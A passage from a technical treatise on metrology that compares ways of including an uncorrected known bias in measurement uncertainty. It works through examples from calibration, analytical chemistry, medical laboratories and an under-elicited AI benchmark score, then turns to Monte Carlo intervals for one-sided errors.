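| 10 | 57.8% | 95.7% | over 99.9% |

When the bias is very large, U is close to 2c|δ|. If c is above 0.5, U grows faster than the bias and coverage approaches 100%. In RSSU, c is exactly 0.5, so U is barely larger than the bias and coverage approaches 50%.

A random sign would not be enough to restore the nominal coverage. If half of a factory's machines read 4 μm low and the other half read 4 μm high, a symmetric interval has the same coverage on every machine, and only the side on which it misses the true value changes. RSSU gives the nominal coverage only if the size of the bias also varies, so that most instruments have a bias well below the value in the formula. Pavese calls the assumption that positive and negative deviations balance out "a very strong one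 and rarely justified".

### Squaring after multiplying: RSSU

RSSU is the engineers' old formula U_RSS, with the known bias replacing the limit on an unknown bias. At r = 2, the half-width is 2.83u_c. If the instrument reads low, the true value is on average 2u_c above the reading. This leaves a margin of only 0.83u_c for all other errors, so the true value exceeds the upper limit about 20% of the time.

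In units of u_c, the margin is

√(4 + r²) − r = 4/(√(4 + r²) + r),

which shrinks towards zero as the bias grows. The upper limit then lies almost exactly at the average position of the true value, so about half of the true values are beyond it.

For the inspection machine, RSSU gives ±11.3 μm with 91% coverage, only slightly better than the 89% from ignoring the bias. For the position indicators, whose 0.5% bias is five times u_c, RSSU gives ±0.54% with 65% coverage.

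Phillips and colleagues consider a part whose specification is four times as wide as the uncertainty interval of a corrected reading. If the bias is four times u_c, the RSSU interval takes up 56% of the specification and the asymmetric SUMU interval takes up 37.5%. The RSSU interval has much lower coverage despite being wider, because it is symmetric.

### Squaring before multiplying: RSSuc

RSSuc has a better theoretical basis. *Bayesian theory of systematic measurement deviations* (Krystek, 2010) derives it from a definition of uncertainty that goes back to Gauss. Under this definition, the uncertainty of any estimate, good or bad, is the root mean square distance between that estimate and the possible values of the measurand.

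In the notation used here, the possible values of Y have a mean of y − δ, the corrected reading, and a variance of u_c². The distance from the uncorrected reading is

Y − y = [Y − (y − δ)] − δ.

The term in square brackets has a mean of zero, so the cross term vanishes when both sides are squared and averaged:

mean of (Y − y)² = u_c² + δ².

The corrected reading has the smallest possible uncertainty, u_c, and any other choice adds the square of its distance from the corrected reading to u_c². For further details, Krystek refers readers to Lira and Wöger's two-page article on results not corrected for systematic effects, *The evaluation of the uncertainty associated with a measurement result not corrected* (1998).

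The derivation is sound, but it gives a root-mean-square error and does not establish coverage. Multiplying by 2 gives 95.4% coverage for a normal error with a mean of zero, but here part of the error is constant and does not need to be doubled. If u_c is tiny, the magnitude of the error is close to |δ|, yet RSSuc gives an uncertainty of about 2|δ|.

With k = 2, the total coverage of RSSuc never falls below 95.4%. On the exposed side, however, the chance that the true value lies beyond the limit exceeds the nominal 2.3% when r is between 0 and 1.33, peaking at 4.2% when r is 0.58. Above r = 1.33, the RSSuc interval is wider than the one from adding the bias to both sides, which has enough coverage.

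This extra width can make products fail their specifications. RSSuc gives the position indicators an uncertainty of ±1.02%, so the maker would fail the 1% specification even though hardly any indicator reads more than 0.7% too high. In the example with a specification four times as wide as the corrected interval, Phillips and colleagues found that the RSSuc interval is wider than the specification when r is 4. A factory that accepted a part only if the whole interval lay within the specification would have to reject every part.

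The result also causes problems when used in another calculation. Klauenberg, Wübbeler and Elster (2019), in *About not Correcting for Systematic Effects*, trace the formula to expected quadratic loss, the average squared error. They conclude that the result is not a standard uncertainty and should not be propagated as one. A calibration certificate therefore should not report an uncorrected value with this uncertainty.

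For a single part measured on the inspection machine, RSSuc gives a standard uncertainty of 6.6 μm and an interval of ±13.3 μm, with 96% coverage. For ten parts laid end to end, a customer who treats the errors as independent calculates ±2 × 6.6 × √10, or ±42 μm. But the total is 40 μm short on average, which leaves only 2 μm of the upper margin, and coverage falls to about 55%. The customer's calculation would be reasonable if ten different machines had measured the parts and their biases were independent, with either sign equally likely.

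### Treating the bias as a rectangular distribution

The third scheme treats the bias as an error known only to lie between −|δ| and +|δ|, for which the Guide's method gives a standard uncertainty of |δ|/√3. Fotowicz (2015), in *Application of bias randomization in evaluation of measuring instrument capability*, notes that ISO 22514-7, an international standard on the capability of measurement processes, treats instrument bias this way.

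A fixed bias lies at the edge of this distribution. Coverage is lowest at r = 3, where the bias is 3u_c and U is 2√(1 + 9/3) = 4 times u_c. U then exceeds the bias by only one u_c, which gives a coverage of 84.1%. This margin slowly grows for larger biases, because U approaches 2/√3 ≈ 1.15 times the bias. Coverage does not return to 95.4% until the bias is nearly ten times u_c.

### The vacuum-gauge example

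*Measurement models involving additive or multiplicative corrections* (Bošnjaković, Karahodžić and colleagues, 2021), from a European project on measurement uncertainty, applies this treatment to real calibration data. The data come from a pressure laboratory in Ljubljana, which compared a vacuum gauge with a reference gauge at 17 pressures. The example also appears in *Good practice in evaluating measurement uncertainty* (van der Veen, Cox and colleagues, 2021), a collection edited by two of the project's metrologists.

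The measurand is the error of the vacuum gauge, meaning its reading minus the true pressure. The reference gauge needs a correction, which Bošnjaković and colleagues set at 0.05% of the pressure, with an expanded uncertainty of 1 Pa. They compare three scenarios:

1. The laboratory applies the correction and includes its uncertainty, which they call best practice.
2. The laboratory leaves the correction out and folds it into the uncertainty as the half-width of a rectangular distribution. They call this "poor (albeit common) practice" for a known bias.
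3. The laboratory ignores both the correction and its uncertainty.

At calibration point 14, the reference gauge reads 4,075.9 Pa and the vacuum gauge reads 4,079.5 Pa. The correction is 0.05% of 4,075.9 Pa, or 2.04 Pa. Applying it reduces the apparent error of the vacuum gauge from 3.6 Pa to 1.56 Pa. In the second scenario, the standard uncertainty for the missing correction is

√(0.5² + 2.04²/3) = 1.28 Pa,

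which makes the expanded uncertainty 2.6 Pa once the uncertainties of the two gauges are included. If the correction is right on average and the errors are normal, the coverage formula gives the last column of this table:

| Scenario at point 14 | Error of the vacuum gauge | Interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction applied | 1.56 ± 1.1 Pa | 0.4 to 2.7 Pa | 95.4% |
| Correction folded into the uncertainty | 3.6 ± 2.6 Pa | 1.0 to 6.2 Pa | 84% |
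| Correction ignored | 3.6 ± 0.55 Pa | 3.05 to 4.15 Pa | 0.5% |

Including the correction in the uncertainty makes the interval more than twice as wide, yet reduces its coverage by 11 percentage points. The bias ratio is 3.6, close to the worst case. The interval extends up to 6.2 Pa, although an error above 3 Pa is very unlikely given the corrected result, and it leaves out quite plausible values between 0.4 and 1.0 Pa.

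Bošnjaković and colleagues did not calculate coverage. They calculated the conformance probability, which is the probability that the gauge's error is within its specification of 0.5% of the reading. They assumed a normal distribution centred on the reported value:

| Calibration point | Pressure | Correction applied | Folded in | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 161 Pa | 72.4% | 73.4% | 87.7% |
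| 8 | 256 Pa | 74.5% | 77.8% | 83.8% |
| 9 | 403 Pa | 87.3% | 85.9% | 88.8% |
| 10 | 648 Pa | 89.2% | 88.6% | 89.9% |
| 11 | 979 Pa | 87.1% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| 12 | 1,611 Pa | 99.3% | 98.3% | 98.6% |

Including the correction in the uncertainty instead of applying it lowers the probability at most of these points but raises it at points 7 and 8. At point 8, the gauge appears to read 0.63 Pa low with the correction and 0.50 Pa low without it. Leaving the correction out moves the result closer to the middle of the specification, which raises the probability more than the slightly larger uncertainty lowers it. At point 11, the error grows from 1.21 to 1.70 Pa without the correction, so the larger error and the larger uncertainty both lower the probability.

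Ignoring the correction makes the gauge look better at four of the six points. The largest increase, from 72.4% to 87.7% at point 7, comes almost entirely from omitting the correction's 1 Pa uncertainty. The size and direction of these shifts depend on where the gauge's error lies within the specification, so a laboratory could not use them as a general guide.

At point 14, all three scenarios give a conformance probability of 100%. The specification there allows an error of about 20 Pa, so even an interval with 0.5% coverage gives the right conformance decision. The poor coverage would matter to someone who used 3.6 ± 2.6 Pa to correct later readings from the gauge.

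### Spreading the bias over a flattened normal distribution

*Systematic effect as a part of the coverage interval* (Fotowicz, 2010) proposes a scheme between adding the bias linearly and combining it in quadrature. It uses a *flattened normal distribution*, which is level in the middle and falls away at both ends like a normal curve. Adding a rectangular random error to a normal one produces this shape.

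The laboratory first adds the bias and the expanded uncertainty of its estimate, |δ̂| + 2u(δ̂). It treats this sum as the 95% limit of a flattened normal distribution centred on zero, and divides by the coverage factor for that distribution to get a standard uncertainty. The factor lies between 1.96, for a purely normal distribution, and 1.65, for a purely rectangular one. It depends on the ratio of the rectangular part's standard deviation to the normal part's, which Fotowicz approximates as

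q = 1 + 2|δ̂|/(3u(δ̂)).

Finally, the laboratory combines the resulting distribution with the other sources of uncertainty.

Fotowicz applies the scheme to measuring a roller's diameter with a micrometer. The micrometer's certificate states a bias of 3 μm with an expanded uncertainty of 2 μm, so u(δ̂) is 1 μm. Adding the bias and its expanded uncertainty gives 5 μm. With q = 3 and a coverage factor of 1.74, the standard uncertainty is 5/1.74 = 2.9 μm. The diameter readings average 19.990 mm, with a standard uncertainty of 1.7 μm from scatter. Combining the two distributions gives a 95% interval of ±6.2 μm.

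Fotowicz assumes that 3 μm is the largest error anywhere in the micrometer's range and that the error at a particular diameter may be smaller. If the bias is instead the same at every diameter, the other errors have a combined standard uncertainty of √(1.7² + 1.0²) = 1.97 μm. The margin beyond the bias is 6.2 − 3 = 3.2 μm, so coverage is Φ(3.2/1.97), or 94.8%. If the certificate's 3 μm is also exact, only the scatter remains and coverage is 97%.

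Both figures are good, and the interval is almost identical to Ue, Synek's exact symmetric interval. With the same inputs and k = 2, RSSU gives ±5.0 μm with 84% coverage, the rectangular treatment ±5.2 μm with 87%, and RSSuc ±7.2 μm with 98%. The interval for a corrected reading would be only ±3.9 μm.

But the good coverage depends on how poorly the certificate determines the bias. Suppose a better calibration finds the same 3 μm bias with a standard uncertainty of 0.1 μm instead of 1 μm. The sum falls from 5 to 3.2 μm and the distribution becomes almost rectangular. The scheme then gives about ±4.9 μm, and if the bias is fixed, coverage drops to 87% even though the laboratory knows the bias better.

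A second micrometer, in the 2015 paper, has a bias of 0.8 μm. Fotowicz obtains an expanded uncertainty of 1.4 μm with the rectangular distribution and 1.6 μm with the flattened normal one, and considers the larger value more reliable. The coverage formula supports this, since for a fixed bias it gives a coverage of about 86% for 1.4 μm and about 92% for 1.6 μm, though both are below the nominal 95%.

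### When quadrature is right

Adding an effect in quadrature is correct when the laboratory does not know its sign or size. The paper *Systematic Errors* illustrates this with a steel rule that expands in the heat. If the experimenters know the rule's temperature during calibration and use, they can correct the length, and no systematic error remains. If they ignore the expansion, they have made a mistake. If they forgot to record the temperature and know it only to within a few degrees, they have a systematic uncertainty.

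In this last case, the best estimate of the length already includes the expansion at the most likely temperature, and the remaining error could go either way. *A Theory of Measurement Uncertainty Based on Conditional Probability* reaches the same result for an instrument whose zero point is not exactly known. The uncertainty of the zero point and the scatter of the readings combine in quadrature. This is right for one reading, but the errors of different readings from that instrument are correlated because they share the same unknown zero error.

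Treating the error as random also suits an instrument with a pass certificate but no calibration data, because the laboratory knows only that the error is within the permitted limits. Font Avila (2026), in *Using corrections to compensate systematic errors in measuring instruments*, notes that the Guide prescribes a rectangular distribution in this case. Its half-width is a limit on an unknown error, whereas treating a known bias as rectangular uses the bias itself as the half-width.

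Font Avila extends this to instruments with known corrections, arguing that a laboratory may use the permitted error limits instead of the correction when the correction hardly affects the result. In one example, a laboratory checks a dial thermometer with 5 °C divisions against a standard that needs a correction of 0.021 °C. Applying the correction gives an expanded uncertainty of 0.58 °C. Leaving it out and allowing for the standard's maximum error of 0.10 °C gives 0.59 °C. Omitting the correction is harmless here because it is about 7% of the standard uncertainty from reading the dial.

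The argument does not extend to larger errors, and Font Avila does not claim it does. For example, a laboratory checking a balance with a permitted error of 2 mg can use the nominal mass of a reference weight that is accurate to 0.3 mg. If the weight is accurate only to 1 mg, the laboratory needs to use the mass on the weight's calibration certificate.

Disagreements between laboratories can also justify a wider uncertainty without a correction. Pavese describes the international arrangement under which national metrology institutes recognise each other's measurements. When a comparison reveals an unexplained systematic difference, the arrangement requires the institutes to enlarge their uncertainties until the results are compatible, but does not advise them to change their measured values. The comparison shows that at least one institute has a bias without identifying which.

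New information can turn an effect treated as random into a known bias. A rectangular distribution suits the 10 ml pipette in the University of Tartu course until the laboratory calibrates it and finds a volume of 10.006 ml. The bias then has a known sign and is more than three times its standard uncertainty of 0.0018 ml. With no other sources of uncertainty, keeping the 10 ml value and entering the 0.006 ml bias as a rectangular half-width gives an interval of ±0.008 ml with about 84% coverage. Correcting the volume to 10.006 ml gives ±0.0036 ml with 95.4% coverage.

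## How the schemes compare when the bias is one-sided and only estimated

A laboratory that does not correct a known bias can widen its uncertainty interval in several ways. Total coverage is a poor guide for choosing between them because it combines misses on both sides of the interval. The laboratory also has only an estimate of the bias, and relying on an estimate affects some schemes more than others.

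### Misses on the exposed side

The following table applies the coverage formula to each scheme with k = 2, treating the bias as fixed. Each cell gives the total coverage, followed in brackets by the chance that the true value lies beyond the limit on the exposed side. Ue is set to give exactly 95% coverage.

| Scheme | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected reading | 95.4% (2.3%) | 95.4% (2.3%) | 95.4% (2.3%) | 95.4% (2.3%) |
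| SUMU | 95.4% (2.3%) | 95.4% (2.3%) | 95.4% (2.3%) | 97.6% (2.3%) |
| SUMUMax | 97.6% (2.3%) | 97.7% (2.3%) | 97.7% (2.3%) | 97.7% (2.3%) |
| Ue | 95.0% (4.6%) | 95.0% (5.0%) | 95.0% (5.0%) | 95.0% (5.0%) |
| RSSuc | 95.6% (4.1%) | 96.6% (3.4%) | 99.3% (0.7%) | over 99.9% (0.04%) |
| Rectangular | 93.8% (5.7%) | 90.4% (9.5%) | 85.4% (14.6%) | 84.1% (15.9%) |
| RSSU | 93.6% (5.9%) | 89.1% (10.8%) | 79.6% (20.4%) | 72.8% (27.2%) |
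| Bias ignored | 92.7% (6.7%) | 84.0% (15.9%) | 50.0% (50.0%) | 15.9% (84.1%) |

At r = 0.5, RSSuc has slightly higher total coverage than a corrected reading, but the true value exceeds its exposed limit almost twice as often. The half-width of RSSuc is 2√(1 + r²) in units of u_c, and the bias uses up r of that on the exposed side. The margin left for all other errors is

2√(1 + r²) − r.

This has its minimum of √3 (1.73) at r = 1/√3 (0.58), where the miss rate peaks at 4.2%. The inspection machine, with r of about 0.75, is close to this worst case. About 4.0% of its parts are longer than the upper RSSuc limit, compared with 2.3% for SUMU.

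Ue has the opposite pattern, with nearly all of its 5% miss rate on the exposed side when the bias is large. Its limit on that side is then the one-sided 95% limit for a corrected reading. That is adequate for someone who wants 95% confidence that a part is not too long. But someone who expects the usual two-sided interval, with a 2.5% miss rate on each side, takes twice the expected risk on the exposed side.

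A combined uncertainty can look acceptably small even when a bias causes frequent misses on one side. *The Image-to-Intervention Workflow in Orthopaedic Surgery* (2026) considers a surgical guide that has to be within 2.0 mm of its planned position. Errors in processing the scan shift it by a fixed 1.0 mm, and two random errors have standard uncertainties of 0.8 and 1.2 mm. The root sum of squares of all three is 1.75 mm, but the guide is within tolerance only 73.7% of the time. It is more than 2.0 mm off in the direction of the bias in 24.4% of cases and in the other direction in 1.9%. Removing the bias would raise the success rate to about 83%, still short of the required 95%, so the random errors would have to shrink too.

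### Other coverage factors

The good total coverage of RSSuc depends on the coverage factor. For any k above 1, the smallest margin on the exposed side is √(k² − 1). With k = 3, this gives a miss rate of at most 0.23%, against 0.13% for a corrected reading. Phillips and colleagues point out that RSSuc and RSSU are the same when k = 1. The coverage of both at that k falls from 68.3% towards 50% as the bias grows.

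Kaplan and Liu (2025), in *Confidence intervals for intentionally biased estimators*, study estimators that accept some bias in exchange for less random error. They centre an interval on the biased estimate but set its width with the standard error of an unbiased one. If the two estimates have the same mean squared error, that standard error equals the square root of the biased estimate's squared bias plus its variance, which makes the interval identical to RSSuc. Its coverage is at least nominal for any size of bias when the confidence level is 91.7% (k = √3) or higher. At levels below 68.3%, coverage can be close to zero. These coverage figures include misses on both sides, so they are consistent with a 4.2% miss rate on one side.

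Kaplan and Liu also shorten the interval by solving for the multiplier that gives exact coverage at the largest bias their assumptions allow. This is the Ue equation with an upper bound in place of the estimated bias. A laboratory that can put a reliable upper bound on its bias could do the same, and coverage would be higher if the actual bias were smaller than the bound.

### More data makes RSSU worse

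Because r rises as a laboratory collects more data, the laboratory moves to the right in the table. In the first section's example, an AI system averages 60% on a benchmark instead of the 65% it would score if properly elicited. Suppose the testers know this shortfall of 5 percentage points, leave the score uncorrected, and allow for the shortfall in the uncertainty:

| Questions | r | RSSU half-width | True value above RSSU interval | SUMUMax half-width |
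|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 11.0 points | 11% | 14.8 points |
| 400 | 2.0 | 7.0 points | 21% | 9.9 points |
| 900 | 3.1 | 6.0 points | 28% | 8.3 points |
| 10,000 | 10.2 | 5.1 points | 42% | 6.0 points |

With 10,000 questions, the upper RSSU limit averages 65.1%, which leaves almost no margin for sampling error. The 65% lies above the SUMUMax interval only 2.3% of the time, regardless of the number of questions. RSSuc is safe for large samples, but its half-width never falls below 10 points, twice the shortfall, so it loses most of the benefit of the extra questions.

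In practice, the testers would have to estimate the shortfall, and asking more questions under the same weak setup would not improve that estimate. If the estimate has a standard uncertainty of 2 points, u_c cannot fall below 2 points and r levels off at 2.5. The RSSU interval then misses the true value on the exposed side about 24% of the time.

### When the bias is an estimate

Consider a laboratory that measures a sample once and a reference material once, with the same standard deviation s for both. The reference value is exact. The standard uncertainty of the bias estimate is therefore s, and u_c is √2 × s. Suppose the true bias is −2s, and the laboratory calls a bias significant if the estimate is larger than 2s in magnitude. Averaging over both random errors gives these results for k = 2:

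| What the laboratory does | Coverage | True value above the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Always corrects | 95.4% | 2.3% |
| Always uses SUMUMax | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| Always uses RSSuc | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| Always uses RSSU | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Uses SUMUMax only if the bias is significant | 89.8% | 10.2% |
| Corrects only if the bias is significant | 87.5% | 10.2% |
| Never corrects or adds the bias | 79.6% | 20.4% |

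RSSU misses less often here than the rate of about 15% implied by the first table for r = 1.4, because half of the variance in u_c now comes from the bias estimate, which affects the width of the interval but not the reading.

The significance test does more harm than the choice between correcting and widening. The test fails to detect the bias half the time, and the laboratory then makes no allowance for it. SUMUMax without the test avoids this, but its intervals average 9.7s wide, compared with 5.7s for corrected readings.

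O'Donnell and Hibbert compared such strategies on a larger scale in *Treatment of bias in estimating measurement uncertainty*. They simulated every combination of correcting and widening that they considered sensible, for both statistically significant and non-significant biases. They ran 125,000 iterations with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the simulated values more evenly over their distributions than ordinary random sampling does. Always correcting the bias did best, and SUMUMax was the best way of widening the interval.

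Both findings fit the normal model, in which the interval for a corrected reading always has the nominal coverage and lies within the SUMUMax interval. But ranking strategies by coverage does not account for interval width or distinguish between the two kinds of miss.

An estimate can also have the wrong sign. If an instrument can only read low and its true bias is half the standard uncertainty of the estimate, the estimate is positive 31% of the time. Correcting for a positive estimate would move the result further from the true value on average. A laboratory that is sure of the direction can treat a positive estimate as zero. This never lowers the upper limit, so the exposed-side miss rate stays at or below 2.3%. The miss rate below the interval rises slightly. In the example with one reference analysis, it goes from 2.3% to 2.4% if the true bias is zero.

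### Why the recommendations differ

Some analytical chemists prefer Ue to SUMUMax for most work because they want a symmetric interval that is simple to report, and Ue is the narrowest one with the required coverage. O'Donnell and Hibbert did not count narrowness as an advantage, so the two recommendations are based on different criteria. Neither recommendation gives special weight to the exposed side, where SUMUMax has about half the miss rate of Ue.

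The same chemists suggest RSSuc for modest biases when the laboratory has few measurements. A standard deviation calculated from five readings is itself uncertain, and the factor for 95% coverage rises from 1.96 to 2.78. With RSSuc, the laboratory only has to replace k with a larger factor. With Ue, it has to solve the coverage equation again for a different distribution. For small biases, little is lost by taking the easier route. With plenty of data and a 95% target, the half-widths are:

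| r | Ue | RSSuc |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.18u_c | 2.19u_c |
| 1 | 2.65u_c | 2.77u_c |
| 2 | 3.64u_c | 4.38u_c |

Chemists also disagree about what counts as a bias. Kadis (2008), in *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty in analytical chemistry*, objects that O'Donnell and Hibbert estimate the bias from a single analysis of a reference material in each run and test it against the scatter within that run. A result 3% above the reference value is three standard deviations high if the scatter within a run is 1%, but one and a half if the laboratory uses its long-term scatter of 2%. Testing against the scatter within a run therefore finds many more significant biases.

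Kadis adds that correcting from one analysis doubles the random variance. Without a correction, the variance of a result is

u² = σ_ε² + σ_run² + σ_lab² + u_meth²,

where the terms stand for scatter within a run, differences between runs, differences between laboratories, and the uncertainty of the method's own bias. With a correction, it is

u_corr² = 2σ_ε² + u_CRM² + u_matr²,

where u_CRM is the uncertainty of the reference value and u_matr allows for differences between the reference material and the sample.

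Kadis expects u_corr to be not much smaller than u, but whether this holds depends on the data. If the first three standard deviations are 1% each and the remaining uncertainties are 0.5% each, u is 1.8% and u_corr is 1.6%, which supports the objection. If laboratories differ by 2% instead of 1%, u rises to 2.5% while u_corr stays at 1.6%, and the correction is well worth making.

The purpose of the result matters too. Kadis argues that a routine laboratory needs results that are good enough for their intended use, not as close as possible to the true value. In this view, the uncertainty should describe how results compare across days, laboratories and methods, and a run's bias is one more source of scatter. O'Donnell and Hibbert instead want the best result for the sample in hand.

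Frenkel and colleagues, who favour correction wherever possible, argue that laboratories often use an incomplete formula for the standard uncertainty of a bias. They propose an alternative that keeps the bias and its uncertainty separate from the scatter of the test results. They also compare a test result with a reference value graphically, by the percentage overlap of their probability distributions. For two normal distributions of equal width, with means two standard deviations apart, the overlap is 32%. The overlap measures agreement between the two values, but it is the same whether the test reads high or low, so it cannot replace a miss rate for the exposed side.

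### The dispute in medical laboratories

Medical laboratories disagree about whether a bias belongs in the uncertainty at all. The dispute concerns ISO/TS 20914, the guide for medical laboratories that ISO (2019) published and confirmed in October 2023. Westgard sets out its three formulas. A laboratory starts with the long-term scatter of its quality control results, u_Rw. If the manufacturer states the uncertainty of the calibrator, u_cal, the laboratory adds that in quadrature. If the laboratory has corrected a bias, it also adds the uncertainty of the correction, u_bias:

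u = √(u_Rw² + u_cal² + u_bias²).

None of the three formulas includes an uncorrected bias. *When bias becomes part of imprecision* explains that the ISO guide requires laboratories to eliminate a medically significant bias or correct for it, at least temporarily. The omission is consistent with that requirement, but it leaves a laboratory that can do neither without a formula.

Rigo-Bonnin, Diaz-Troyano and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation of the measurement uncertainty*, fill this gap with a separate equation for a bias that the laboratory cannot eliminate. As Westgard gives it, the equation is

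u = √(u_Rw² + u_cal² + b²),

where b is the observed bias. Multiplying by k = 2 makes this RSSuc. Westgard prefers to shift the interval, and gives an extreme example with a true value of 100, a bias of +10 and no random error. The laboratory reports 110. The shifted interval shrinks to the true value, 100, whereas RSSuc gives a range from 90.4 to 129.6 with the factor of 1.96 that Westgard uses.

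An essay in Westgard's *Quality Requirements and Standards* rejects including the squared bias in the uncertainty at all, on the grounds that a bias is not a component of uncertainty. It criticises a study of a test for the liver enzyme GGT, in which u_Rw was 1.4%, u_cal 1.06%, u_bias 1.45% and the bias 8.85%. Combining all four gives a standard uncertainty of 9.14%, which exceeds even the minimum standard of 6.68%. The study concluded that the test had a calibration problem.

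Leaving the bias out reduces the uncertainty to 2.3%, well within the stricter standard of 4.45%. The 8.85% bias is not a standard deviation, as the essay points out, but if the laboratory leaves the results uncorrected and reports ±4.6%, the interval contains the true value only about 3% of the time. Including the squared bias at least shows that something is wrong. Reporting the 8.85% bias next to the 2.3% uncertainty would show this more clearly, and the laboratory would know what to fix.

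The critics of the ISO guide do not all want the same remedy. Farrance, Frenkel and Badrick (2020), in *ISO/TS 20914:2019*, list several problems with it, including its treatment of bias uncertainty and statistical procedures they consider incorrect. *The top-down approach to measurement uncertainty* compares several other guides, which use different formulas. Eurolab, a European association of laboratories, includes the average deviation from the target value in the bias term. Cofrac, the French accreditation body, uses the variation in the average biases between rounds of external tests, and divides a half-range by √3 to get the uncertainty of those tests. A constant bias therefore counts in full in Eurolab's calculation but adds nothing to the variation Cofrac uses.

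Recent papers still differ on whether to include u_bias. *Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainty in Clinical Chemistry* (2025) applies the full ISO formula, including u_bias, to 31 routine tests at a hospital in India. *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty results calculated by two different methods* (2025), on blood alcohol testing, drops u_bias from the ISO calculation because external quality checks found no significant bias. The ISO guide permits this, but Ellison and Williams would keep the term.

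The Singapore Accreditation Council's *A Guide on Measurement Uncertainty in Medical Testing* (2025) tells laboratories to test whether a bias is significant at the 95% level. If it is not, they leave it uncorrected and may include its uncertainty. If it is, they investigate it and correct it "if possible". The guide gives no formula for cases where correction is impossible.

In *Measurement Uncertainty Guide*, written for the College of American Pathologists, Gulati and Becker (2026) work through a potassium test with an average of 4.69 mmol/L and a standard deviation of 0.31 mmol/L. They set the calibrator's uncertainty to zero, as they allow when no figure is available, and obtain an interval of ±0.61 mmol/L. A constant bias of −0.31 mmol/L would barely change these figures, but coverage would fall from 95% to 83%, and nearly all the missed true values would lie above the interval. They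 rely on other checks to catch such a bias. If a laboratory fails an external proficiency test for any reason other than a clerical error, they consider its uncertainty estimate void.

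## Asymmetric intervals by Monte Carlo when only the sign of the bias is known

The schemes so far all start from a value for the bias. If a laboratory knows the sign of an error but not its size, it can describe the error with a probability distribution that lies entirely on one side of zero, correct the reading by the mean of that distribution, and calculate an interval that extends further on one side of the corrected reading than on the other. This asymmetry comes from the shape of the distribution, whereas SUMU's comes from leaving a known bias in the reading.

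### Two one-sided errors in the Guide

The first of two examples in clause F.2.4.4 of the Guide is measuring the height of a column of liquid with a scale that should be vertical. If the scale leans by an angle β, it measures a sloping length l, and the true height is l·cos β. A cosine is never greater than one, so the lean can only make the reading too long. For small angles, the excess is a fraction β²/2 of the length, with β in radians.

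Suppose the lean is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. If the scale can lean only within one plane, the fraction has a mean of σ²/2 and a variance of σ⁴/2. If it can lean in any direction, the mean is σ² and the variance is σ⁴. For a reading of 1,000 mm and a σ of 1° (0.0175 radians), the mean error and its standard deviation are both 0.30 mm in the second case. The best estimate of the height is therefore 999.70 mm, with a standard uncertainty of 0.30 mm from the lean.

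The correction has to be the mean error rather than the most probable error, which is zero in both cases. No negative errors exist to balance the positive ones, so an uncorrected reading is 0.30 mm too long on average.

The second example is a titration, in which a chemist adds a reagent until a signal, such as a colour change, shows that the reaction is complete. The amount added is always slightly more than the reaction needed. The Guide offers two distributions for the excess:

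| Distribution of the excess | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular, from 0 to C₀ | C₀/2 | C₀²/12 |
| Half-normal with scale σ | σ√(2/π), or 0.80σ | σ²(1 − 2/π), or 0.36σ² |

A half-normal distribution is the distribution of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero. If the chemist assumes that the excess is anywhere up to one drop (0.05 ml), the rectangular row applies, and the chemist subtracts 0.025 ml from the result and includes a standard uncertainty of 0.014 ml.

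The cosine error helped prompt the 2026 amendment to the Guide. At the January 2025 JCGM meeting, the uncertainty working group reported that the Guide treated nonlinear models correctly in this example but incorrectly in the main text. One delegate worried that 10,000 calibration laboratories might have to recalculate their uncertainties. Walter Bich replied that the practical effect would be small because routine calibrations rarely involve the affected terms.

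### What the sign alone establishes

Suppose an AI system's test score y is too low by an unknown amount b because the testers under-elicited it. The score also contains normal random error ε with a standard deviation of 3 points. Then

y = Y − b + ε, and so Y = y + b − ε, with b ≥ 0.

Only random error can make the reading higher than the true score, so the limit y − 1.645 × 3, or y − 4.9, is below the true score at least 95% of the time, however large b is. The sign of b alone gives no upper limit. To set one, the testers need some information about the size of the shortfall, and the limit is only as reliable as that information.

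Suppose they assume that b is half-normal with a scale of 10 points. About 68% of shortfalls are then under 10 points and about 95% are under 20. The mean is 8.0 points and the standard deviation is 6.0. The usual method corrects the score to y + 8.0 and gives

u_c = √(6.0² + 3²) = 6.7 points.

With k = 2, the interval runs from y − 5.5 to y + 21.4.

If the testers left out the correction but kept this u_c, they would report y ± 13.5, and the true score would be above the interval 20% of the time. They could instead use RSSuc, which here means putting the mean square of b, 10², under the root. This gives y ± 20.9, an interval 42 points wide instead of 27. It contains the true score exactly 95.4% of the time, but when it misses, the true score is nearly always above it.

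### Monte Carlo propagation step by step

The usual method treats the corrected result as normally distributed. This is a poor description here, because the possible true scores extend much further above the mean than below it. In a 2008 supplement to the Guide, known as JCGM 101, JCGM describes a method that keeps the shape of every distribution. For the test score, it works as follows:

1. Write down the model, Y = y + b − ε.
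2. Assign a distribution to each input. Here b is half-normal with a scale of 10, and ε is normal with a standard deviation of 3.
3. Choose the number of trials, M, say one million.
4. In each trial, draw one value of b and one of ε at random and calculate Y.
5. Take the mean of the million values of Y as the estimate and their standard deviation as the standard uncertainty.
6. Sort the values from smallest to largest and read off the interval. The 25,000th and the 975,000th values enclose 95% of them.

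The mean is still y + 8.0 and the standard deviation is still 6.7, but the interval now runs from about y − 2.6 to y + 23.4. For a reading of 60%, the interval is 57.4% to 83.4%, compared with 54.5% to 81.4% under the usual method.

The usual interval contains the true score 95.7% of the time, slightly more than the nominal 95.4%. But the true score is above the upper limit 4.0% of the time and below the lower limit only 0.3% of the time, when each figure should be 2.3%.

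JCGM recommends at least 10,000/(1 − p) trials for a coverage probability p, which is 200,000 for a 95% interval. A million trials usually give the length of the interval to one or two significant digits and take a few seconds for a simple model. In this example, the standard error of the upper limit is about 0.03 points with a million trials, but would be 0.8 points with a thousand. An adaptive version adds trials until the results are stable to the required number of digits.

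These figures measure only the error of the calculation. Running more trials brings the answer closer to what the assumed distributions imply, but it does not show whether the testers chose the right distributions.

### Which 95% interval

Many intervals contain 95% of the sorted values. One runs from the smallest value to the 950,000th, and another from the 50,000th to the largest. JCGM defines two such intervals. The *probabilistically symmetric* interval leaves the same probability beyond each limit, and the *shortest* interval is the narrowest that contains 95%. To find the shortest, a computer compares the widths of all the intervals that span 950,000 of the sorted values.

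A *one-sided limit* puts the whole 5% on one side. For the test score, the choices are:

| Interval | Limits | Width | True score below | True score above |
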